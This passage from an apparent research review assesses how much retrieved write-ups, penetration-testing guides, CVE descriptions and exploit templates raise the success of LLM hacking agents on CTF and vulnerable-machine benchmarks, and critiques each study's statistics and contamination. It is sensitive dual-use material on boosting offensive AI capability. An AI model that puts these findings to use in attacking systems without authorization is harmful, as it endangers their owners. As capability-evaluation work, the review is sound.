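### How good was the search?

The best argument that CRAKEN underestimates the value of write-ups is that its retrieval was poor. The document grader passed only 43.8% of the retrieved documents, even though its prompt said that the test need not be stringent. The grounding check then rejected 72.7% of the hints as unsupported by the documents. Of the hints that passed, 95.2% also passed the last check, which tested whether the hint answered the query.

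The high rejection rate could mean that the model writing the hints made things up, or that it added correct facts from its training, which a strict grounding check would also reject. The graders are language models too, so these percentages include their errors.

Retrieval may have helped an agent solve a 2019 challenge that used a faulty implementation of RC4, an old encryption method. Of the agents compared in the paper, only CRAKEN with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it. The search returned write-ups about different challenges, some involving other ciphers, and the hint described a type of mistake they had in common, which is how a method document is supposed to help. But agents often solve a challenge in one run and fail it in the next, so the hint may not have been the reason for this single success.

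### The claim about attack techniques

The CRAKEN abstract also claims that the system "solves 25–30% more techniques than prior work". The techniques come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack methods, such as guessing passwords by brute force or exploiting a public-facing application. Shao and colleagues used a mapping from the earlier D-CIPHER work that lists the techniques each challenge requires, and counted how many techniques each agent had completed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CRAKEN completed 34, D-CIPHER 27 and EnIGMA 26.

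The count includes a technique once for each solved challenge that involves it. The benchmark has 211 such pairings of challenge and technique. CRAKEN and D-CIPHER covered the same 15 distinct techniques, so retrieval did not extend the agent to any new kind of attack.

The measure also depends heavily on which challenges an agent happens to solve. The graph version solved two more challenges than the standard version but scored only 30. It would be safer to read the claim as restating the same result, nine challenges gained and five lost, in units that make the difference look larger.

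### What models know and what they can apply

If models already knew most of what write-ups contain, that would help explain CRAKEN's weak results. Ji and colleagues tested models' knowledge with CTFKnow, a set of 3,992 questions. They selected roughly 1,100 write-ups, and GPT-4 extracted up to two lessons from each. Each lesson consisted of a situation, a method and an example. A DeepSeek model then removed lessons and questions that did not match the source, leaving 1,996 lessons with two questions each. The model being tested chooses the right method from a list of four in one question and has to supply the method itself for the same situation in the other.

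| | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2% | 35.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79.2% | 30.4% |
| Five student players, on a sample | 63.3% | 32.7% |

Ji and colleagues conclude that models have learned the techniques but struggle to match them to a situation. The drop from the first column to the second is too large for guessing to explain. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, and correcting for this still leaves GPT-4o at about 84%.

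Part of the gap may simply reflect that recognising an answer is easier than producing one, for people as well as models. The students' scores fell by about half too. The grading of open-ended answers was also strict. GPT-4 Turbo accepted an answer only if it would achieve the same effect as the reference answer without any changes, so it could have rejected sound alternatives in situations with more than one solution.

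The comparison between Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo is better evidence because it holds the format constant. The two were almost level on multiple choice, but GPT-4 Turbo was 15 points ahead on the open-ended questions. GPT-4 Turbo marked its own answers, which might have inflated its score, but a model from another company gave it an even higher score of 55.3%. So two models can be about equally good at recognising techniques but differ a lot in how often they come up with the right one. A corpus of write-ups could help if the search finds the right technique when the model does not think of it.

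Even with a relevant write-up, the model has to carry out the attack. Ji and colleagues read logs from earlier agents and found cases in which the model had the correct idea but failed for practical reasons, such as being unable to install a library or debug its own script. In one challenge, it needed to factorise a large number but never tried the online databases that list known factors. A write-up might have mentioned those databases, but it would not have fixed a failed library installation.

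### Separating retrieval from better tools

CTFAgent, which Ji and colleagues built in response, addresses both problems by retrieving lessons in two stages. When the agent opens a file of code, the system compares it with vulnerable snippets from past write-ups and returns the two closest lessons, to help the agent recognise the flaw. Later, when the agent states an idea for exploiting the flaw, the system uses that idea as a query and returns lessons on how to carry it out.

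The other half of the system is a better working environment. The agent can exchange messages with a remote server line by line, use a stronger decompiler (a program that turns compiled software back into readable code), and get tips when it misuses a tool. The improvement of over 80% on two benchmarks reported in the abstract combines the effects of both halves.

Ji and colleagues also ran the system with each half removed in turn. The benchmarks' original agents had neither half, so including them gives all four combinations needed to separate the effects. InterCode-CTF has 100 fairly easy challenges from picoCTF, a competition run by Carnegie Mellon University, and NYU CTF Bench has the same 200 challenges used to test CRAKEN.

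| Benchmark and tools | Solved without retrieval | Solved with retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF, basic tools | 39 | 61 | +22 |
| InterCode-CTF, better tools | 59 | 73 | +14 |
| NYU CTF Bench, basic tools | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| NYU CTF Bench, better tools | 13 | 18 | +5 |

Retrieval's share of the improvement depends on whether retrieval or better tools are added first. Averaged over both orders, retrieval accounts for 18 of the 34 extra challenges solved on InterCode-CTF and 2.5 of the 10 on NYU CTF Bench. On NYU CTF Bench, the harder benchmark, retrieval helped only when the agent also had better tools.

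The 39 and the 8 are less comparable with the other figures than they look in the table. They come from different agents, and the InterCode-CTF one solved nothing after its fourth round, while CTFAgent could continue for 30. The rows with better tools therefore give the cleanest measurements of retrieval. In those rows, retrieval added 14 points on InterCode-CTF (unpaired interval about +1 to +27) and 2.5 points on NYU CTF Bench (interval about −3 to +8). The paper gives the 13 solved challenges as 7.5%, but 13 of 200 is 6.5%. Both gains come from single runs with GPT-4 Turbo. The NYU CTF Bench gain is close to CRAKEN's two points, which came from a different agent and a different set of write-ups.

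With retrieval, the agent identified the flaw in 82 InterCode-CTF challenges and solved 73 of them, compared with 76 identified and 59 solved without it. Most of the 14-challenge gain therefore came from turning a correct idea into a working solution. This fits the claim that models fail to apply what they know. It is a little surprising that retrieval helped less with recognising flaws, since that is the problem the open-ended questions were supposed to reveal.

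Write-ups may suit easy challenges because these tend to reuse standard techniques, so a lesson from one competition transfers to another. Some of the larger gain could also come from write-ups of the test challenges themselves. Ji and colleagues list three criteria for keeping a write-up, which concern its length, its format and whether it describes the challenge. None of these excludes the competitions that supplied the test challenges, whereas CRAKEN's rule did.

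Ji and colleagues found that retrieval sometimes misled the agent by returning a lesson that did not fit the situation. They suggest using a larger and cleaner corpus, but CRAKEN's results with its combined collection indicate that a larger one may not help.

CTFAgent also entered picoCTF 2024, where it solved 19 of 46 challenges and finished in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 teams. An agent without retrieval or the system's other main component solved 12. No run in the competition removed only retrieval, so the result shows that the full system works but not how much retrieval contributed.

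### Are write-ups too shallow?

Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *KryptoPilot* that the problem with these systems is their documents, and that the model can reason well enough if it has the full text. Hard cryptography challenges often come from research papers, and one wrong parameter can make an attack fail. A short lesson extracted from a write-up leaves out such details.

Their first piece of evidence is a test on nine cryptography challenges, each built around a technique from a known paper. GPT-5.1 attempted each challenge in a single reply, with no document, the paper's abstract or the whole paper.

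| | No document | Abstract | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges with correct reasoning | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Average correctness of the code | 9% | 13% | 50% |

This is by far the largest effect of documents in any of these studies. On one challenge, the model reasoned correctly without a document but incorrectly when given only the abstract.

But the test favored the documents, because Liu and colleagues chose challenges that depend on a particular paper and then supplied that paper. Supplying it reveals which technique to use, and finding that out is often the hardest part. A perfect search engine would find the right paper every time, but CRAKEN's was far from perfect. A language model scored the code by comparing it with a reference solution, so a high score does not mean that the attack worked. Abstracts are also a poor substitute for lessons from write-ups, because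 the lessons in CTFAgent's corpus are written to explain a procedure and abstracts are not.

The full system, KryptoPilot, finds its own documents. When the agent decides that it lacks knowledge, it searches the web, archives of research papers and public code, converts the results to text and saves them for later use. Because an open search can lead to published solutions, Liu and colleagues screened out direct solutions and kept competition and challenge names out of the queries.

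KryptoPilot solved 29 of 52 cryptography challenges from NYU CTF Bench with web research and 26 without it. The difference is 5.8 percentage points, but the unpaired confidence interval runs from about −13 to +25, so the test is too small to support a firm conclusion. Running several lines of reasoning in parallel, including one from an extra high-effort model, added two solved challenges, nearly as many as web research did.

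KryptoPilot's standing instructions recommend software libraries for particular classes of cryptographic problem and list 18 code repositories. The paper describes these as part of the system's prompts, separate from its web research, so the version without research may have kept them. If it did, the comparison measures what searching adds for a model that already has these recommendations, and a model working from memory alone might have gained more.

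I find the paper's account of the failures most telling. Liu and colleagues report that KryptoPilot often misidentified the kind of attack a challenge required, or worked on one stage and lost track of the overall challenge. Sometimes it had nearly the right strategy but did not take the last step. If missing detail were the main obstacle, an agent with access to full papers should have failed mostly when it could not find the information it needed. These failures look more like the failures to apply knowledge that Ji and colleagues described, though in a much newer model.

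Both accounts could be right about different challenges. A write-up may add little about a common technique, while the nine-challenge test suggests that the full text of a specialised paper can make a large difference if something leads the agent to the right paper.

KryptoPilot also competed in six live events in 2025 and solved 26 of 33 cryptography challenges. The challenges were new, so this result is good evidence of the system's ability. But the system had web research throughout, so the result doesn't show how much the research contributed.

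### Newer models on the same challenges

Most of these measurements are old for this field. The models in CTFKnow date from 2024 or earlier, and those in CRAKEN from April 2025 or earlier. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025. None of the three papers has results for a model released in 2026.

Baseline scores on the benchmarks have risen quickly. *CyberEvolver* (2026) calculates that the best version of NYU CTF Bench's original agent, which used GPT-4, solved 10 of the 200 challenges (5.0%). D-CIPHER reached 19.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The cryptography challenges allow a further comparison, because KryptoPilot used almost the same set.

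| Agent | Model | Documents | Cryptography challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFAgent | GPT-4 Turbo | Lessons from write-ups | 4% |
| D-CIPHER | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 15% |
| CRAKEN, standard search | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Write-ups | 12% |
| KryptoPilot | GPT-5.1 and a smaller open model | Reading list only | 50% |
| KryptoPilot | GPT-5.1 and a smaller open model | Reading list and web research | 56% |

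The agents differ as well as the models, so the rise from 15% to 50% does not isolate the effect of the models. Liu and colleagues also reran CTFAgent, which provides a partial check. It solved 21 of 52 cryptography challenges in their test, compared with two solved in its original test. They do not clearly state which model they used, but a newer model is the most likely reason for the jump, since CTFAgent's design and corpus were already fixed.

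Retrieval had its clearest success on InterCode-CTF, but that benchmark now leaves less room to measure improvement. Ji and colleagues gave o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, the 27 challenges that CTFAgent had failed, and it solved 11. Shao and colleagues describe the benchmark as saturated by an agent from Turtayev and colleagues that had no retrieval. An agent that already solves nearly every challenge can't gain the 14 points that GPT-4 Turbo gained from write-ups. Repeating the experiment with current models would require harder challenges and write-ups that the models haven't already seen.

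## Testing penetration-testing guides as the document source

Penetration-testing guides are broader than write-ups and cover general situations, such as what to check when a machine runs a certain service. Several studies use HackTricks, a free online guide to attack techniques and privilege escalation, which means going from an ordinary account to full control of a machine.

The tests are also different, because the target is usually a whole machine. The agent has to look around, find a weakness, get in and then take control. Few agents manage all of this, so researchers often count the steps an agent completes.

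### Two more tasks out of 21

In *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024), Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues built a benchmark from 13 machines on VulnHub, a site that offers deliberately vulnerable systems for download. They found three public walkthroughs of each machine, confirmed that the steps worked and divided the routes to full control into a total of 152 small tasks. Their agent was PentestGPT, an early tool in which a language model suggests actions and a person carries them out.

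They then improved PentestGPT in three stages and tested each version on two of the machines, using Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. PentestGPT used only the last five exchanges, so it lost earlier findings. The first change added a running summary of its findings. The second replaced its free-text plan with a structured to-do list. The third added retrieval from HackTricks, split into 500-word chunks. The system retrieved the three chunks closest to the current summary, a reranker kept two, and the model read those when it added tasks to its list.

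| Version | Funbox (8 tasks) | Symfonos 2 (13 tasks) | Total (21 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PentestGPT | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| With summaries | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| With summaries and to-do list | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| With summaries, to-do list and retrieval | 6 | 8 | 14 |

All the changes together added five completed tasks, but retrieval alone raised the total only from 12 to 14. With retrieval, the agent gained two reconnaissance tasks and the privilege-escalation task on Symfonos 2 but lost a reconnaissance task on Funbox. If no other outcomes changed, McNemar's test on three gains and one loss gives p ≈ 0.63. Each version ran only once. The summaries, which contained only the agent's own findings, added as many tasks as the guide did.

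The order in which the changes were added may also have made retrieval look more helpful than it was. With the to-do list, the agent had completed one fewer task on Symfonos 2, where the model put every entry from a long file listing on its list and kept working through them despite corrections. Retrieval then added HackTricks passages at the stage that puts tasks on the list, so some of the three-task gain on that machine may have come from fixing this problem. The experiment didn't include a version with summaries and retrieval but no to-do list, which would have tested this.

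Even the agent without retrieval received outside text. Whenever the model told the tester to search for an exploit, the tester pasted in the full description of the vulnerability. Every version could therefore request text about its specific target, and HackTricks added documents about methods. After a failed task, testers also supplied the correct command and its outcome so that they could score the next one. A score of 14 out of 21 therefore doesn't mean that the agent got two-thirds of the way on its own.

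Isozaki and colleagues conclude that retrieval seems beneficial overall, because penetration testers rely heavily on research. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment is mainly of historical interest. The model's input in these runs held only about 8,000 tokens, so two 500-word passages would have filled about a sixth of it. Current models can take in much more of a guide, but they have probably learned more of its contents in training, so the effect today could be larger or smaller.

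### A completed machine and a possible answer sheet

*VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removed the human operator. It gives reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation to separate agents, and a summariser passes findings from one phase to the next. Kong and colleagues ran it with Llama 3.1 405B on six machines from the same benchmark. When they added a corpus made from HackTricks and HackingArticles, a community security blog, the system completed one machine, WestWild, from start to finish without human help.

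The paper compares this result with the PentestGPT runs from the 2024 study, which human operators carried out, so the scaffold and the operator differ as well as the documents. A better baseline is VulnBot without retrieval, which completed 0.57 of the WestWild tasks in the best of five runs in an earlier experiment in the same paper. The rise to 1.00 is large, but it may amount to three more tasks on one machine, since 0.57 is about four out of seven.

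If the retrieval result is also the best of five runs, one complete run was enough to score 1.00. Like pass@5, a best-of-five score can't show whether the documents made success more reliable.

Switching models in the same system made a difference comparable to adding documents. Without documents, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.83 on Victim1, compared with 0.33 for Llama. On WestWild, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.71, so giving Llama documents helped more there than switching models. Two machines are too few to show which change usually helps more.

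The corpus may also have contained the answers. Every machine in the benchmark has at least three public walkthroughs, because the benchmark's creators needed them to define the tasks. Kong and colleagues do not describe removing walkthroughs from their corpus, and it is unclear whether the HackingArticles text included any for the six machines.

If the documents included a walkthrough of WestWild, the result there would show mainly that Llama can follow directions for a machine someone has already solved. The scoring would make the effect look even stronger, because the tasks come from walkthroughs and a retrieved walkthrough could match the scoring sheet almost step by step. The 2024 experiment used only HackTricks, so it is less exposed to this problem.

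The gains could come from walkthroughs of the test machines or from general guides. Retrieval helped most on Victim1 and WestWild, as it would if the corpus had walkthroughs for only those two machines. But they are also the shortest of the six, with five and six tasks in the original benchmark, while Symfonos 2 has 13. A general guide might be enough for an agent to complete a short attack. Deleting every page that describes one of the six machines and rerunning the system would help separate the two explanations.

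VulnBot's retrieval store holds records of tasks the system has completed as well as the published guides, which creates another possible leak. If those records carried over between runs on the same machine, a later run could retrieve the system's own earlier solution. The results would then reflect practice on the target as well as the value of the guides, so the store should start each run with the same contents.

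### Does a model need special training before a guide helps?

In *xOffense*, Phung, Le and colleagues (2025) kept VulnBot's three phases and changed the model. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, by training it further on specialised data that included write-ups of more than 1,000 practice machines, turned into questions and answers with worked reasoning. The original and the fine-tuned copy attempted the same six machines, with and without retrieval from a corpus that again drew on HackTricks and HackingArticles.

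This design tests the fine-tuned and untuned models both with and without documents. Many of the scores appear only in charts, but the interaction for WestWild can be calculated from the text. Without documents, the fine-tuned model scored 0.63 higher than the untuned one. With documents, the fine-tuned model scored 1.00 and the untuned one 0.25, a gap of 0.75. The documents therefore added 0.12 more to the fine-tuned model's score than to the untuned model's. Because 1.00 is the maximum score, the difference might have been bigger on a harder machine.

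The documents helped the untuned model too. It scored 0.25 on WestWild with them and at most 0.08 without them, a gain of at least 0.17. No system in the comparison scored above 0.71 on WestWild without retrieval, so the fine-tuned model scored at most 0.71. Limits like these also give a range for some of the fine-tuned model's gains.

| Machine | Gain from fine-tuning, without documents | Gain from documents, fine-tuned model |
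|---|---|---|
| Victim1 | +0.55 | +0.17 to +0.45 |
| Library2 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| WestWild | +0.63 | +0.29 to +0.37 |

Fine-tuning added more than the documents did on all three machines, but it doesn't seem to be required for using a guide, since the untuned model made some progress on WestWild. On Symfonos 2, a longer test, the untuned model scored only 0.13 even with documents, while the fine-tuned model gained 0.16 from them. Phung and colleagues argue that retrieved information is not enough unless the model has also learned to use it in an attack.

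Another explanation is that the untuned model was too weak to manage a long test, and that a stronger general model would have used the guide just as well. VulnBot offers some support for this, because Llama 3.1 405B completed WestWild with retrieval and without special security training. In SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained far more from documents than Flash Lite did, without fine-tuning for the tasks. Adding a stronger untuned model to the xOffense experiment would show whether specialised training matters or only general ability does.

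VulnHub was one of the three main sources of machine write-ups in the training data, and the six test machines also come from VulnHub. Phung and colleagues state that the training data does not overlap with the tests, but they don't show how they checked. If some overlap remained, the fine-tuned model could have learned the solutions during training, which would inflate its score without documents.

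The experiment compares training on security text with searching it. Even with no overlap, it is not a clean comparison between documents and a better model, because fine-tuning on write-ups also gives the model their contents, through its weights. The two methods can complement each other, since training can teach general habits while retrieval supplies details when the agent needs them.

As in VulnBot, the scores on these machines are the best of five runs, so small differences are hard to trust. The paper's main result comes from a different benchmark, AutoPenBench, where the fine-tuned model completed 24 of 33 tasks and the untuned model completed 10. The paper attributes part of that advantage to retrieval, but it compares runs with and without retrieval only on the six VulnHub machines, so the 14-task difference doesn't show whether the documents helped.

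### Systems that add retrieval along with other changes

PentestAgent, which scored poorly in the PentestEval comparison described earlier, combines retrieval with a team of specialised agents. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with four other systems on the 104 web challenges in XBOW. The paper lists retrieval as PentestAgent's source of security knowledge and prompts as the source for the others. The table gives the percentage of challenges each system solved in the best of three trials.

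| System | Source of security knowledge | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestAgent | Retrieval | 34 | 49 | 42 | 46 |
| VulnBot | Prompts | 39 | 45 | 44 | 46 |
| Cochise | Prompts | 34 | 43 | 39 | 39 |
| AutoPT | Prompts | 28 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| PentestGPT | Prompts | 27 | 42 | 36 | 39 |

PentestAgent averages 42.8% across the four models, and VulnBot, apparently without its retrieval module, averages 43.5%. As in PentestEval, the systems differ in more than retrieval, but the averages show that a system with retrieval does not always score higher overall than one without it.

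Deng and colleagues argue that retrieving tool documentation is a workaround for older models' poor knowledge and helps less as models improve. Their evidence is that the gap between the best and worst systems narrowed with GPT-5, from 44% to 22.5% of the lowest score. In percentage points, the gap fell only from 12 to 9, and much of the relative change comes from the rise in the lowest score.

When the model changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5, PentestAgent also rose from joint second place to first. It might have fallen in the ranking if newer models had made its documents redundant. Its four-point lead over VulnBot could be due to chance or to something other than retrieval, but the table provides little direct evidence that documents are becoming less useful. Testing this would require running PentestAgent with and without its corpus on each model.

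Newer systems combine retrieval with even more components. *Red-MIRROR* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory that several agents share and a process for checking their work. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, in that process the system tries variations of a failed input within a turn and takes a majority vote across turns before moving on. Comparing all of Red-MIRROR with an older agent would measure the combined effect of these changes, so the result could not be used to estimate document uplift.

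The same caution applies to PentestGPT v2, which Deng and colleagues built after studying existing agents. Its "Tool and Skill Layer" includes fixed interfaces to 38 security tools, ready-made combinations of actions that experts often use, and retrieved knowledge. In the paper's ablations, this layer contributes most on short tasks. Because that result is for the whole layer, better interfaces could produce much of it even if the agent never read a document.

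PentestGPT v2 also retrieves the agent's own findings, which a memory system stores outside the model's input and brings back when the agent needs them. This can stop an agent from forgetting a password it found an hour earlier, but it adds no outside knowledge. An ablation that switches off everything called "retrieval" could remove both the guide and the agent's notes, and the notes may well be more valuable. In VulnBot runs that used no document retrieval, removing the summariser that carries findings forward cut completed subtasks from 55 to 27.

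### Failures that knowledge can fix

To find out why agents fail, Deng and colleagues read the logs of 200 unsuccessful attempts, 40 from each of the five systems, and divided the failures into two types. Type A failures are gaps in capability. Typically, the agent has the right idea but lacks the tool or uses the wrong syntax. In Type B failures, the agent has shown that it has the necessary tools and knowledge but manages the attack badly.

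| Failure | Share of the 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| **Type A: gaps in capability** | **42%** |
| Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| **Type B: failures of planning and memory** | **58%** |
| Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| Committing too early to one line of attack | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | 12% |
| Failing to connect the steps of an attack | 12% |

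On this account, documents could fix at most 42% of the failures, and probably fewer, because they can't supply a missing program. Kong and colleagues' study of earlier models supports this. They classified 203 failures by Llama models working without VulnBot's scaffold and found that lost context was the most common cause, at 42%, while incorrect command parameters accounted for 19%.

Deng and colleagues tested part of their explanation by giving the original PentestGPT the tool documentation and usage instructions it had lacked. Its success rate on the 104 XBOW challenges rose from 27% to 38%, an 11-point gain with an unpaired 95% interval of about −2 to +24 points. This is the closest their study comes to isolating the effect of documents. It probably overstates what ordinary retrieval would achieve, because the researchers supplied material they knew was missing and the agent didn't have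 to find it in a large corpus.

The gain is also smaller than the theory would suggest. According to the paper, 68% of the failures on XBOW are Type A, and better tooling resolves them. But PentestGPT had been failing 73% of the challenges, and the documentation reduced that by 11 points, or only about 15% of its failures. Some of the remaining Type A failures may have needed new software, and some agents may have fixed one problem and then run into another. Either way, the share of failures that look like gaps in knowledge is a poor predictor of how many successes a manual will add.

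Type B failures became more common as attacks grew longer. The XBOW challenges usually take one to three steps, while attacks on GOAD, a simulated company network of five computers, take five to ten. On GOAD, 79% of the failures persisted even with better tools. An evaluator who tests a guide only on short challenges may therefore overestimate its value for attacks on a whole network.

To reduce Type B failures, PentestGPT v2 estimates how promising each line of attack is. It bases the estimate on how many steps probably remain, how strong the evidence is, how full the model's context window is and how often similar attempts have succeeded. It then uses the estimates to choose whether to explore further, attack or give up on a path. In a controlled test, adding this difficulty assessment cut the Type B failure rate from 58% to 27% and left the Type A rate unchanged.

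The two types are less distinct than that result might suggest. Type A mainly describes an agent that knows what to do but can't carry it out, and Type B an agent that knows enough but plans badly. An agent that never thinks of the right technique fits neither description well, except perhaps under "missing knowledge". Yet this is the failure a guide like HackTricks should be best at preventing. A guide that lists what to check next could also improve planning. In the 2024 experiment, the retrieved passages went to the part of the agent that chose its next tasks, and two of the three additional tasks it completed on Symfonos 2 were in reconnaissance.

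## Testing documents about the target's own vulnerability

A testing guide helps an agent look for a flaw, whereas a description of the flaw tells it what is wrong with the target, and often where, so only the exploitation remains. Finding a flaw can take longer than exploiting it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) cites one study in which human experts took about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report, and another in which automated tools took a median of 324 days to find flaws in real software. The gap is very large, although people and tools work too differently for a strict comparison.

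A simple model shows what to expect from such a document. Let F be the probability that an agent finds the flaw by itself, and E the probability that it exploits a flaw it knows about. If the description only replaces the search:

success without the description = F × E

success with the description = E

document uplift = E × (1 − F)

If an agent's F is 10%, the description raises its score by 72 percentage points when its E is 80%, but by only 9 when its E is 10%. The apparent benefit of the same document therefore depends heavily on how well the agent uses what it knows. A stronger model could gain more because its E is higher, or less because its F is higher.

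### GPT-4 with and without the CVE description

The best-known result comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, in which Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested LLM agents on 15 real vulnerabilities in websites, Python packages and container software. Fourteen had CVE entries, and the other came from an academic paper. The agent was a 91-line program that gave GPT-4 a web browser, web search, a terminal and a code interpreter. GPT-4 exploited 87% of the vulnerabilities when given a description of each one, and 7% without the descriptions.

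| | With the description | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited in at least one of five attempts | 13 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Flaw correctly identified | Supplied | 5 of 15 |
| Average number of actions | 24.3 | 21.3 |

The 87% figure is pass@5, which counts a flaw as exploited if at least one of five attempts succeeded. With the description, a single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. The paper gives no single-attempt figure without the description, but the agent exploited only one flaw in that condition. If it again had five attempts at each flaw, it succeeded in one to five of 75 runs, or 1% to 7%. On that assumption, the description raised the single-attempt success rate by 33 to 39 points, less than half the 80-point difference in the headline comparison.

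Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between results with and without the description, even with only 15 vulnerabilities. McNemar's test gives p below 0.002 whether or not the one vulnerability exploited without the description was also exploited with it. Memorization of old flaws is also a weak explanation, because 11 of the 15 became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those 11 with the description.

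A better objection is that 87% is probably too high for vulnerabilities in general because of how Fang and colleagues chose the flaws. They kept only vulnerabilities in open-source software that they could reproduce, and they couldn't reproduce some because the CVE descriptions had too little detail. The descriptions left in the test are therefore probably more useful than the average CVE entry.

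Web search also makes it harder to tell which document helped the agent. An agent with a description could search for more material on the same flaw, possibly including a published exploit, while an agent without one didn't know what to search for. The 80-point difference may therefore be partly due to other pages that the agent found using the description. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Fang and colleagues withheld their prompt from the public version at OpenAI's request and offered it only to people who asked.

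The other nine models tested, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, exploited nothing even with the description. In the simple model, their E was zero, so no description could have helped them.

Without the description, GPT-4 identified five flaws but exploited only one, compared with 13 when it had the description. The description might have helped by supplying details such as the affected page or the conditions for triggering the flaw, but the sample is too small to show that it helped with anything beyond finding the flaw. The agent may have identified each of the five flaws in only one of five attempts. If so, at the 40% success rate for single attempts, it would exploit two on average, and one or none about a third of the time.

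Fang and colleagues noticed that, without a description, the agent usually chose one type of attack and kept trying versions of it without going back to consider others. Deng and colleagues later classified this early commitment as a planning failure. The document may therefore help partly by stopping the agent from choosing the wrong type of attack, and an agent that plans better would need it less.

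### Adding exploit templates to a known identifier

*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and separated finding a flaw from exploiting it. The researchers built 70 vulnerable web systems from two public collections, Vulhub and Vulfocus. The largest group, 27 systems, had injection flaws, in which the software treats a user's input as a command. The others had flaws such as broken access controls, unsafe file handling and configuration errors. The researchers rebuilt each system before every run so that nothing remained from earlier attacks.

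The documents were a "Verified Empirical Knowledge Base" of standardised proof-of-concept templates. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each ran with and without this knowledge base in two scaffolds, HexStrike-AI and CyberStrikeAI. HexStrike-AI divides the work among several agents and keeps their tool output separate, while CyberStrikeAI keeps everything in one shared space.

Each run had two phases, and each phase had its own metric:

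targeted vulnerability recall = systems whose flaw the agent identified / all systems

functional success rate = systems the agent exploited / systems that entered the exploitation phase

In the first phase, the agent had to name the exact CVE identifier. If it failed, the researchers gave it the correct one, so all 70 systems entered the second phase, exploitation. As in PentestEval, a mistake in the first phase couldn't lower the score for the second.

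| Scaffold and model | Flaw identified, without → with templates | Flaw exploited, without → with templates |
|---|---|---|
| HexStrike-AI, Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% → 87.1% (+33 points) | 61.4% → 81.4% (+20 points) |
| HexStrike-AI, GPT-5 | 47.1% → 80.0% (+33) | 54.3% → 77.1% (+23) |
| CyberStrikeAI, Gemini 3 Pro | 61.4% → 84.3% (+23) | 55.7% → 77.1% (+21) |
| CyberStrikeAI, GPT-5 | 45.7% → 87.1% (+41) | 44.3% → 64.3% (+20) |

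The gains in exploitation are similar across the four comparisons. The unpaired 95% intervals are wide, for example about +5 to +35 points in the first row, but all four exclude zero. The templates removed between 36% and 52% of the failures. GPT-5 gained three points more than Gemini 3 Pro in one scaffold and one point less in the other, so there is no sign that the benefit depended on which of these two models was used.

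The exploitation column measures how much a template helps an agent that already knows the name of the flaw. The agent in the GPT-4 experiment started with nothing, so the document gave it more new information. This probably explains much of why the gain was 80 points in that experiment and only 20 here, though the models, targets and number of attempts also differ.

Neither metric measures how often an agent completes a whole attack, identifying the flaw and then exploiting it without help, but the counts set limits on that rate. Without templates, HexStrike-AI with Gemini 3 Pro identified 38 flaws, so it can't have completed more than 38 attacks. With templates, it identified 61 and exploited 57. Since there were only 70 systems, it must have done both on at least 48. Templates therefore added at least ten complete attacks, or 14 percentage points. The same calculation gives minimum gains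 of 10, 6 and 7 points for the other three rows. The true gains could be much larger.

Yu and colleagues also ran five scaffolds with Gemini 3 Pro on 50 of the systems. Identification rose by 28 to 40 points in all five. Although the scaffolds used the same model and templates, their gains in exploitation ranged from 8 points for NeuroSploit to 24 for HexStrike-AI. In 51 cases from runs without templates, an agent failed to identify the flaw but exploited it after receiving the identifier, so agents often needed only the identifier to exploit a flaw.

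### How closely do the templates match the targets?

Yu and colleagues do not report how many of the 70 flaws had their own template in the knowledge base, and they ran no condition with those templates removed. If the knowledge base held a template for each system in the test, the experiment compared agents with and without target-specific documents. If it held only general examples of each type of attack, the templates were method documents, and a gain of 20 points would be far more impressive than the small gains from write-ups.

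The identification results suggest that many of the templates described the targets' own vulnerabilities. An agent earned credit only for the exact CVE identifier, which a general lesson about injection flaws would not contain. With templates, agents correctly identified the vulnerability in 16 to 29 more of the 70 systems. The paper attributes this improvement to matching the target's fingerprints and version details, which suggests that the knowledge base linked particular products to particular flaws. An agent could then find the identifier by comparing the target with the entries, instead of having to recall it.

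The templates were probably not ready-made solutions, though. Agents that had both the correct identifier and the knowledge base still failed on 19% to 36% of the 70 systems. NeuroSploit, the scaffold with the smallest gain, checks the agent's output against strict rules, which Yu and colleagues say limits how much it can vary an attack. That limit should hardly have mattered if copying the templates had been enough, so NeuroSploit's low score suggests that agents had to adapt them. But this is weak evidence, because NeuroSploit solved only four more systems with templates than without.

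The limitations the researchers list support the narrower interpretation. They write that adding knowledge helps models reproduce known vulnerabilities and reveals that the models depend on earlier exploit templates. To test agents on unknown flaws, they propose giving the agent only the affected part of the application and the general type of weakness, without an identifier that leads to published material.

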